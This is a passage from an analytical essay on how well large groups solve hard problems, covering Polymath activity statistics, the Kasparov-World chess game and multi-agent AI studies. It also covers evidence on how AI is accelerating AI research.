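Gargiulo and colleagues collected every post from Polymath projects 1, 4, 5, 8 and 15. The most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 percent of the posts in every project except Polymath4, where the most active fifth wrote that share. Polymath1 had 118 contributors and 1,867 posts, so its 12 or so most active contributors averaged about 125 posts each, while the other 106 averaged three or four.

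People also tended to reply to others about as active as themselves. Gargiulo and colleagues compared the actual replies with simulations that kept each person's level of activity but distributed replies at random. In the real projects, core members replied to each other more often than in the simulations, and so did occasional contributors. A newcomer's suggestion was therefore less likely to get a direct reply from the leaders than chance would predict, though the leaders may have read and used it without replying.

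Because a person can write many posts without supplying the ideas, Gargiulo and colleagues devised an innovation index. They compiled a dictionary of about 25,000 mathematical terms, largely from the titles of Wikipedia pages, and recorded which terms each post used. The similarity of two posts is the number of terms they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if one post uses the terms "prime", "sieve" and "entropy" and another uses only "prime" and "sieve", their similarity is two thirds.

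An innovative post differs from earlier posts but resembles later ones. Its score is −ξ log ν, where ν is its average similarity to earlier posts (giving less weight to those written long before it) and ξ is its average similarity to later ones. For example, a post with a similarity of 0.2 to later posts scores 0.32 if its similarity to earlier posts is also 0.2, but 0.92 if its similarity to earlier posts is only 0.01.

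Gargiulo and colleagues grouped participants by how active they were and compared each group's share of the top-scoring quarter of posts with its share of all posts. The most active group wrote more of the top posts than expected in Polymath1, Polymath4 and Polymath8. The next most active group did so in Polymath15, and the occasional contributors did so in Polymath5. The researchers concluded that no rule determines in advance who the innovators will be.

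Differences between the projects may explain some of this. In Polymath8, Tao and a few others introduced everyone else to the ideas in Zhang's proof, so one would expect the core to supply the new terms. In Polymath5 no approach became dominant, which left more room for outsiders to change the subject. But the index measures only whether new vocabulary catches on, so an idea that people discuss for weeks and then abandon scores higher than a comment that completes a proof in familiar terms. Polymath5's occasional contributors scored best on this measure, but the project never found a proof. Still, the result agrees with Cranshaw and Kittur's finding that some people who rarely commented on the first project made very important comments.

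### More people, more posts

Gargiulo and colleagues also counted daily posts and participants, averaged over a week, and found that posts grew roughly as the number of participants to the power 1.46. When the number of participants doubled, posts rose to about 2.75 times as many, or about 38 percent more per person. The core members posted more on days when more occasional contributors were present. Gargiulo and colleagues argue from this that the occasional contributors made the core more productive.

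A simpler explanation is that exciting developments attract more people and prompt more comments. When somebody announces a possible proof, onlookers arrive with questions and the regulars have more to discuss. Daily counts cannot separate this from any stimulating effect of the crowd.

More posts do not necessarily mean more progress. The exponent was 1.30 for the first Polymath project, which had its proof within six weeks, and 1.46 for Polymath5, which never got one. Extra posts also make a project harder to follow. With an exponent of 1.46, anyone trying to read everything has 2.75 times as much to read when the number of participants doubles.

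Researchers have argued over the same question in open-source software. Didier Sornette and colleagues, in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014), studied 164 software projects and found that output usually grew faster than the number of active developers, with an exponent of about 1.5 for the Apache web server. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues then studied 58 larger projects and found that output per person fell as teams grew.

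*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) applied each team's method to the other's projects. Sornette's method showed increasing returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, while Scholtes's method showed decreasing returns in 130 of 159 Sornette projects. The choice of projects therefore mattered less than the method of calculation. Sornette's team had left out statistically weak results, which tend to show little effect. Scholtes's team had included the first months of each project, when a few founders often upload a large amount of older code and so appear extraordinarily productive. The Polymath exponent comes from a calculation much like Sornette's, so a different method might have given a different answer.

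Even a real effect could be due to who is in the group rather than how its members work together. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, point out that a larger group is more likely to include one of the rare people who contribute an enormous amount. If one person in twenty writes 100 posts and everyone else writes one, a typical group of five has no such person and writes five posts, while a typical group of forty has two and writes 238. The larger group writes nearly fifty times as much with only eight times as many people, even though its members haven't influenced each other.

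This cannot fully explain Polymath, since individual core members also wrote more on busy days. But in software, according to Maillart and Sornette, the advantage of size disappears when more than 30 to 50 developers are active at once, as the exponent falls to about 1 or less. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (2019), which covers more than two million users of GitHub and Wikipedia, likewise finds that people do more in larger groups, but only up to a point.

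Counting steps forward would be a better test than counting posts, and the data to do this now exist. In 2016, MIT PRIMES, a research scheme for school students, and the Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community, launched CrowdMath, a programme modelled on Polymath. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a dataset of the programme's discussions, with posts labelled by their role, such as starting the thread that led to a proof, contributing a lemma, completing the proof, or claiming a proof with a serious error. Researchers could use these labels to check whether busier discussions produce more accepted proofs.

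### Research problems and Olympiad problems

The four short Olympiad projects, known as mini-polymaths, can be usefully compared with the full projects because they had the same format and dozens of the same participants. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) points out that participants could trust that an Olympiad problem had a solution that needed no advanced mathematics. All four groups solved their problems.

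*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) found that a few people dominated the research discussions much more than the Olympiad ones. This fits Gowers's explanation that even a small contribution to his project required understanding the big picture. An Olympiad problem takes a few minutes to understand, so more people can join in. The discussion also ends before anyone has time to fall behind. The dominance of a few people may therefore have more to do with the difficulty of research than with the blog format.

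Comments in the research projects were also more polite, contained more hedges and stayed closer to the wording of the original problem than those in the Olympiad projects. Replies came faster on average in the Olympiad projects, but the fastest exchanges took place in the research projects.

Kloumann and colleagues then tested whether a program could pick out the research comments that participants had marked as highlights. It did better than chance, but the task was much harder than telling research comments from Olympiad ones, which a program could do with about 90 percent accuracy from style alone. Graduate students in applied mathematics identified the highlights about as well as the best programs. A comment's text was a better guide to whether it was a highlight than the reactions to it were, so the most important comments were not simply the ones that set off the most discussion.

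Gowers's case for pooling ideas assumes that a group will recognize the good ones. The participants may have been better at this than the students, since they knew the problem and had followed the discussion. But if trained outsiders find it difficult, a project will depend on the few people who know enough to judge. A proof assistant doesn't remove this difficulty, because it can check whether a step is correct but not whether it is important.

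Kloumann and colleagues caution against generalizing from one site. They add that the Polymath rules encouraged quick, small comments, whereas mathematicians more often think alone for long periods, so the format may have made the work more accessible but less natural.

### Why conversation scales badly

Nielsen blamed the small size of the first Polymath project on the effort of following a growing conversation. He compared it with open-source software, where thousands of people can work on one program. A new programmer has to read the current code, often only part of it, but can ignore earlier versions and the arguments that led to them. In the Polymath project, it was hard to know the current state of the proof without reading much of the discussion.

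Open-source projects also keep public lists of bugs, from which a newcomer can pick a small one and fix it while paying attention to only a few other people. Nielsen thought a similar system for problems of limited scope might help mathematics, though he did not think a bug list was quite the right model. The Equational Theories Project later used a very similar system, a list of tasks on GitHub, and Lean files now play the role that the current code plays in an open-source project.

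These tools help people share settled results and well-defined tasks. When nobody knew what the next task should be, as with the last Busy Beaver machines or the hardest equational laws, participants went back to talking in small groups.

Nielsen also suspected that the first project stayed small partly because it succeeded so quickly. Linux and Wikipedia took years to build their communities. The Busy Beaver Challenge ran for two years before its proof was complete, and it attracted far more people than any Polymath project.

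### Kasparov versus the World

In the mathematical cases, no crowd competed openly with an individual on the same problem. Polymath8 and Maynard came closest, but Maynard was trying not to compete with the group and had learned from its posts. The best example of a direct contest is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then widely considered the strongest player in the world, and the public.

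Microsoft hosted the game between Kasparov and the World Team on its website. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes the format: the two sides moved on alternate days, and the World Team chose its moves by vote. Four young players coached the team and recommended moves. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, with more than 5,000 voting on a typical move, and Microsoft reported over 3 million visitors to the site. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He later wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

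Voting by itself does not produce strong chess. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, easily beat an online crowd that voted on its moves. In Kasparov's game, 2.4 percent of the votes on one turn were for illegal moves. Weak votes do limited damage, though, because they are spread across many moves. If a position has 30 possible moves and half the voters choose at random, each move gets less than 2 percent of the total vote from them, and a good move needs only modest support from the other voters to win. This lets the crowd follow good advice, but someone still has to provide it.

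Most of the advice came through Irina Krush, a coach who was 15 years old and the US women's champion. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), she recalls that a public relations company working for Microsoft recruited her through friends at the chess website smartchess.com. Two of the other three coaches had higher ratings, but she was the only one who spent much time on the public forum. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that no one had played in a recorded game. It attacked two of Kasparov's pawns at once and made the position much more complicated. She persuaded another coach to recommend it too, and it won 53 percent of the vote.

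Krush also maintained a public analysis tree, which set out possible moves, replies, and the best arguments for and against each line. She took ideas from the forum and from strong players who wrote to her. The tree saved people from examining moves that others had already refuted, and it gave voters a reason to trust her. They followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On move 18 the other three coaches all preferred a different move, but hers won by 43 percent to 35. Alexander Khalifman, a much stronger player who belonged to a group of Russian grandmasters, had suggested it. One move later, people on the forum found a flaw in that group's analysis.

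People disagree about who Kasparov's opponent really was. During the game he hinted that he was playing the Russian grandmasters, and he later claimed it was Krush's management company. Some voters also thought a few experts had done the work while everyone else followed. Krush disagreed and said she had often relied on ideas from unexpected sources. Her account seems closer to the truth, since dozens of amateurs used computers to explore lines and their findings went into the tree. But most of the 50,000 only voted. The game therefore had much the same structure as a Polymath project, with a few leaders, dozens of real contributors and a large audience.

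The endgame shows how fragile this arrangement was. On move 51 the vote went against Krush's advice, apparently because somebody had tampered with the voting. Exhaustive computer analysis later confirmed that the team made its losing mistake on move 54. Kenneth Regan, a strong player and computer scientist who helped coordinate the World Team, has admitted that he was the first to suggest that move. He had also written *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*, a good guide that explained the position in 30 steps so that any player could help, but the team still adopted his mistake.

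We cannot conclude from one loss that an individual is better than a crowd. The rules favoured the weaker side, because a champion's speed and memory matter less when everyone has a day to think and can consult books and computers. But Kasparov could read much of his opponents' discussion, and he had help of his own. Comparing this game with Karpov's is more informative. Both crowds chose moves by voting, but the one that faced Kasparov had coaches, a forum and an analysis tree, and it played far better, so organization probably mattered more than the number of voters.

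A chess game is also easier to join late than a research project. A newcomer to the game needs to know only the current position, whereas an unfinished search for a proof has no equivalent summary of its current state.

### Applying the three tests

Only some of the groups solved a problem that strong individuals had failed to solve, the clearest example being the group that determined the fifth Busy Beaver number. The first Polymath project also did, but its core included two Fields medallists, so it was hardly a case of ordinary minds replacing exceptional ones. The Equational Theories Project had no earlier attempt on the same scale to be compared with, and the formalization groups checked proofs instead of finding them.

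Strong mathematicians may never have tried an open problem before it is solved. At the end of October 2025, the Erdős site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke explain that "open" roughly meant at least one professional mathematician had searched for a published solution and not found one.

The groups have a better claim to speed. Pease and colleagues quote the science writer Philip Ball's judgement that lowering the bound on prime gaps as far as Polymath8 did might have taken years if mathematicians had published their improvements in separate papers, as usual. However, making fast progress with a known method is a different achievement from finding a better method, as Maynard did.

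Most of the groups would have struggled without one or two particular people. Some had a crucial idea or carried out a step that others thought impractical, as mxdys did. More often they coordinated the work, as Tao did in Polymath8 and the Freiman-Ruzsa project, and as Krush did for the World Team without being its strongest player. This kind of leadership should be easier to replace than a rare insight, and the maintainers of the Equational Theories Project shared it among several people. But few people volunteer for it, and without it a project can end up with faulty definitions, as Meta's textbook project did.

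Adding contributors led to more progress mainly while there were still independent tasks to work on. The Equational Theories Project and the Busy Beaver Challenge both settled nearly all their cases with general methods, and a few people then did most of the work that could not be divided. The first Polymath project also narrowed to a small group of contributors.

The other participants may still have been necessary, because at the start nobody could have named the people who would matter at the end, and an open invitation is a good way to find them. This is an advantage of crowds, but it comes from searching many minds for the right one rather than from combining them.

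### Chosen problems and famous hosts

The organizers of these projects chose their problems deliberately. Gowers picked a theorem already known to be true, and Polymath describes his aim as a "specific, and feasible-looking goal". Tao picked the equational laws because they suited a crowd. *CrowdMath* describes the problems its organizers look for as "approachable yet research-level". The success of such projects partly reflects how well the organizers chose. Choosing a good problem is an important part of research, but the projects' record is weak evidence of how a crowd would do on a problem chosen only for its importance.

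Fame had a similar effect on who took part. An invitation from Gowers or Tao reached more people, and stronger mathematicians, than one from someone unknown. But fame was not enough by itself, since both men took part in Polymath5, which failed, and Tao led the later Freiman-Ruzsa extensions, which went slowly.

The evidence also comes disproportionately from successful projects. Gargiulo and colleagues studied only the five of the sixteen Polymath projects that had led to a peer-reviewed publication, because participants had abandoned the others too early to leave enough data. We do not know whether the failed projects also had a core that did most of the work, or whether some of them failed because no core formed. The evidence on AI formalization projects has the same gap. Anthropic mentions earlier failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem but gives detailed figures only for the successful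 one.

Timing may have helped as well. Aniket Kittur, who analysed the first project with Cranshaw, told Inverse, in *Dream Teams*, that it was "a bit of a perfect storm", because it began when people were experimenting with new ways of working together online. He thought this was why such collaborations had not become common, and he and Gowers saw the difficulty of assigning credit as another obstacle. Novelty cannot have been essential, though, because Polymath8 drew 199 people four years later, against 118 for the first project. The format was familiar by then, but Zhang had just given mathematicians a surprising theorem and a number that anyone could try to lower.

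## What the cases suggest about research by many AI systems

AI companies can run thousands of copies of a model at once and increasingly use them for research. The eight cases suggest that groups of AI agents will do best on problems that split into parts whose results are easy to check, and that the size of the group will help much less on other problems. But most of the evidence comes from groups of people, and groups of AI agents differ in their makeup, how they work and which mistakes they make.

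### Copies of one worker and crowds of different people

Most participants in the human projects worked in their spare time, and few could have done what the core contributors did. A company running AI agents can use its best model in every role. The copies can work around the clock and start from the same files and notes, whereas a newcomer to the first Polymath project had to read hundreds of comments. Lack of time and uneven ability therefore limit AI groups much less than human crowds. Coordination is still a problem. None of Meta's 30,000 runs traced the faulty definitions to their source, even though all used the same strong model.

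Running more copies of a model also gives up one of the main benefits of a crowd, which is that an open invitation can bring in an unknown person, like mxdys, who thinks differently. Varied prompts and some randomness make the copies behave differently, but they all learned from the same data and may miss the same things.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that even different models share many mistakes. One of their datasets covers 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time, though people would probably also match more often than that, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, errors matched more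 often among the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

Shared errors also weaken review. When the researchers used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Lean's kernel does not have this weakness, so shared errors do less damage where agents must supply formal proofs.

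Forecasting has no such checker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by three companies' models for 568 events whose outcomes are now known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

Some variety is still much better than none. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and roles outperformed sixteen identical agents, whether the agents voted on an answer or debated it. An AI company could therefore get part of the benefit of an open invitation by mixing models, but probably not all of it, because the best models make the most similar errors.

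### Three models of what extra workers add

Simple models show how much can depend on the kind of work. One assumes that 10 percent of a project cannot be divided, another that output grows as the square root of the number of workers, and another that each worker makes a separate attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success:

| Model | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
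| Fixed serial work | 5.3 times as fast | 9.2 times as fast | 9.9 times as fast | Equational Theories Project |
| Diminishing returns | 3.2 times the output | 10 times the output | 32 times the output | Mathlib |
| Independent attempts | 1% chance of success | 10% chance | 63% chance | Erdős problems |

Suppose one worker needs 100 days for a project, and 10 of those days go on serial steps, which must be done one after another. A hundred workers could split the other 90 days' work and finish it in 0.9 days, so the project would take 10.9 days, and adding more workers could never bring it below 10.

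The Equational Theories Project looked much like this, with three weeks of mostly routine work followed by six months on a few hundred hard questions. A million more volunteers for the routine work could have saved at most those three weeks. The comparison is only approximate because people could work on different hard questions at the same time, but the hardest counterexample needed months of successive revisions.

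Faster workers would shorten the steps that cannot be divided among more workers. If each of the hundred also worked ten times as fast, the indivisible steps would take one day instead of ten, and the whole project would take 1.09 days. AI systems may therefore gain more from speed than from numbers on work of this kind, unless something else, such as an experiment, limits how fast the project can go.

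If output grows as the square root of the number of workers, a hundred workers produce ten times as much as one, and the hundredth adds only about a twentieth of what the first did. Nobody has measured how Mathlib's output depends on its number of contributors, but its recent growth has probably only held steady as contributors increased, which would mean even weaker returns.

Weak returns from adding workers matter less when workers are easy to add. No mathematical society could recruit 10,000 times as many volunteers, but an AI company can run 10,000 copies of a model. Under the square-root rule, those copies would produce 100 times the output of one.

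If 1,000 independent attempts at a problem each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If each attempt has no chance of success, making more attempts doesn't change that.

A small chance of success is hard to distinguish from no chance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, all 172 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at 56 of the conjectures failed. If the attempts were independent and their average chance of success was 2 percent, the chance of them all failing would be at most 3 percent. If the average was 1 in 1,000, they would probably all fail. A thousand attempts at one problem might therefore produce a solution, but they could cost $300,000 at the trial's original budget of $300 each.

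An average success rate of 1 in 1,000 could also mean that a model solves one problem in a thousand every time and never solves the others, in which case repeating the attempts would not help. The Erdős results are closer to this case, since repeated attempts at a problem mostly had the same outcome. A different model, or a person with another background, might be more likely to solve the remaining problems than another thousand copies of the same model.

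### One agent or several at equal cost

The formalization projects lack controlled comparisons, but some exist for small teams and shorter tasks. The main difficulty is making these comparisons fair. Five agents that talk for several rounds use many times as much computing as one agent that answers once, and a single agent also improves if it can think for longer or make several attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine studies for this problem. In 123 comparisons, a team of agents beat one agent answering once. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent answered several times and the researchers combined its answers, for instance by majority vote.

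In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, five agents answered a question and then debated it. Averaged over 14 combinations of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and debate raised this to 71.5 percent. A simple vote on the five answers before the debate did better than the debate, at 74.7 percent.

Debate can lower accuracy because agents who are right may give in to those who are wrong. Suppose that in each round, 30 percent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10 percent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If 80 percent start out right, 6 percent of the group switches to the right answer and 8 percent switches away from it, leaving 78 percent right. Further rounds bring the figure closer to 75 percent. With the same switching rates, a group that starts below 75 percent becomes more accurate.

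Communication should help most when agents know different things. In one of his own experiments, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent only part of the evidence. After debating, the agents still scored below random guessing among the four options. Having the evidence within the group is evidently not enough if the agents don't share or use it.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the amount of thinking more strictly. They used questions that require several linked facts, and limited the text that a single agent or a whole team could generate while reasoning. The unit is the token, which is a word or part of a word. These are the averages over four models and two sets of questions:

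| Thinking limit | One agent | Five kinds of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% right | 28.0% to 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% right | 33.3% to 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% right | 38.7% to 42.3% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, since neither side had room for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent beat every kind of team on average, but at 10,000 the best teams nearly matched it.

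Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Whatever one agent tells another comes from the material it has read, so the message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material does, and it usually contains less. An agent that has read the material and makes perfect use of it should therefore do at least as well as one that relies on messages about it.

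Real models do not use their material perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the material with random ones, a team that worked in stages did better than the single agent. This exception matters for research, where there may be far more relevant papers, code and failed attempts than one agent can keep track of. For example, nobody would expect a single agent to read all 13 million lines of the Fermat formalization before adding to it.

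The nature of the task matters even more in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One agent got as many steps in total as the whole team, which is a looser match than equal tokens. On command-line tasks the results were mixed. On the other five, average scores changed as follows when a team replaced the single agent:

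| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could look into different sources at the same time while a coordinator combined their findings, and the average score rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. In Minecraft, each action depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, although looking it up is instant, and another check the inventory, although every agent could see it. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, while the teams succeeded between 17.0 and 34.6 percent of the time.

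These results agree with the mathematical cases. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If this holds more widely, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, although companies will then assign harder ones. The software tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5, are now well behind the best available.

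A group of AI agents can do worse than a single agent, even with more computing. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy on logical reasoning fell by about 27 percent when the number of agents running the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B rose from one to eight. The computing required grew roughly as the square of the number of agents, because each had to read what the others wrote, as participants do in a Polymath discussion.

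Larger teams are harder to evaluate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build the same web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call eight the most efficient size, but total token use rose throughout, and lower use per agent may only mean that each agent did less. The researchers did not measure how software quality changed with group size.

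None of these experiments involved open research problems or thousands of agents. They are good evidence that discussion among agents doesn't make up for a task that can't be divided, but weak evidence about large projects in which agents mostly work separately and exchange checked results, as on Prove2Me.

### Why AI research differs from mathematics

A mathematician needs little apart from time to test an idea, and an agent working in Lean can check a finished proof with little computation. AI researchers usually have to run experiments on chips that other experiments also need. A hundred agents can propose a hundred changes to the way a model learns, but if there are only enough chips to test ten at once, the other ninety must wait.

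A common model of this multiplies research labour by the computing available for experiments, each raised to a power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. With ten times the labour and the same computing, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. If computing also doubles, it is about 4.8 times as fast. If both powers were 0.5, extra labour alone would follow the square-root rule exactly.

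The model assumes that labour can always partly make up for scarce computing, for instance when researchers choose better experiments. It would be too optimistic if a result depended on one large experiment that no amount of thought could replace.

Results in AI research are also harder to trust. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out can take an expensive training run. Test scores vary by chance, and developers can improve them without making a model more useful. If all the agents share a misconception, they may all accept a misleading result, and there is no proof checker to catch the error.

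Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, are closer to mathematics because anyone can measure the result as a number, much like the bound in Polymath8. We should expect large groups of agents to speed up this sort of work long before they speed up the choice of which large experiments to run.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best outside evidence on AI-assisted AI research comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

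This figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. The main public measurement combines many test scores and gives 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

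METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers.

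Tadepalli objects that training is only one use of computing. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them. He estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half once this growth in research computing is included. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit, since AI may have made the extra computing worth buying. The disagreement still matters for forecasts because it is harder to add chips than agents.

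METR's estimate compares one period with another at a single company, so it does not show how progress depends on the number of agents. Better models, more copies of them, faster work by the same number of agents, and researchers who had learned to use the models well would all raise the estimate. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, a company would have to give the same model, computing and research problem to groups of different sizes.

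Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks speed is the better way to picture the effect. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from the doubling of overall progress and subtracts the part that comes from larger training runs, which implies that better methods are arriving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If computing for experiments and labour matter equally, research labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, she guesses that the increase in research labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

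Cotra compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, rather than to each researcher becoming a team of ten, because ten people rarely do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If she is right, METR's result is evidence for fast assistants more than for large crowds. But the tenfold figure comes from a simple model, and the twelvefold one from people's impressions of their own work.

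Counting output would not settle the question either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

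METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself with little human help, may soon begin, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. More public data may help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing among uses.

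### Lone geniuses and extra researchers

People argued about the value of extra researchers long before AI systems could do research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that human science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He saw no more progress between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had far more scientists. He thought an extra decade was worth much more than extra people. One explanation he considered was that discoveries have to be made one after another, which is the fixed serial work described above.

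He also thought a small group of very bright researchers might build human-level AI before Google or the US government did. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said the problem might need good people with freedom to explore, and that he did not expect "warm bodies" or "warm computers" to solve it.

In *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013), Chris Hallquist replied that people give single geniuses too much credit. Popular accounts name Einstein as the inventor of the atomic bomb, but building one took further basic science and a project of more than 100,000 people. Thomas Edison depended on a whole laboratory. Nobel Prizes increasingly go to several people, and single-author papers have become rare in the sciences.

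Hallquist agreed that doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time needed to solve a problem. His best argument is that scientific problems have been getting harder. If each discovery takes more work than the last, a growing number of scientists can make merely steady progress even though every one of them is useful. Yudkowsky's comparison of two forty-year periods does not rule out this explanation.

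The best reply to Hallquist is that we can't infer from a team's size how many people could have supplied the crucial idea. The Manhattan Project needed its 100,000 people mainly after physicists had found that a chain reaction was possible. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Polymath8 improved a bound on prime gaps that Zhang had proved alone. The Busy Beaver proof supports Hallquist more, because it combined many people's methods.

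Hallquist was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about who would build powerful AI. Yudkowsky predicted small groups, but large companies with enormous amounts of computing power developed today's leading systems. A commenter under Hallquist's post had guessed in 2013 that the easiest route would be to put many people and a lot of computing power on the problem, without any deep philosophical insight. The outcome counts less against Yudkowsky's view that time is worth more than the number of people, because computers can give researchers something like extra time. Cotra describes their effect at Anthropic this way.

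Bostrom's position, that large groups excel only at problems that can be divided into parts, lies between these two. The best reply is that nobody knows in advance which problems can be divided. For example, the density Hales-Jewett theorem looked indivisible, but a series of fairly small ideas led to a proof. A group that gets better at dividing problems may therefore solve some that Bostrom would expect it to fail to solve.

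His imagined MegaEarth is also a poor guide to groups of identical AI models. Its huge population produces more Newtons because people differ from one another, whereas a million copies of an ordinary model contain no Newton. But if one model reached Newton's level, its owner could run a million copies of it the same day.
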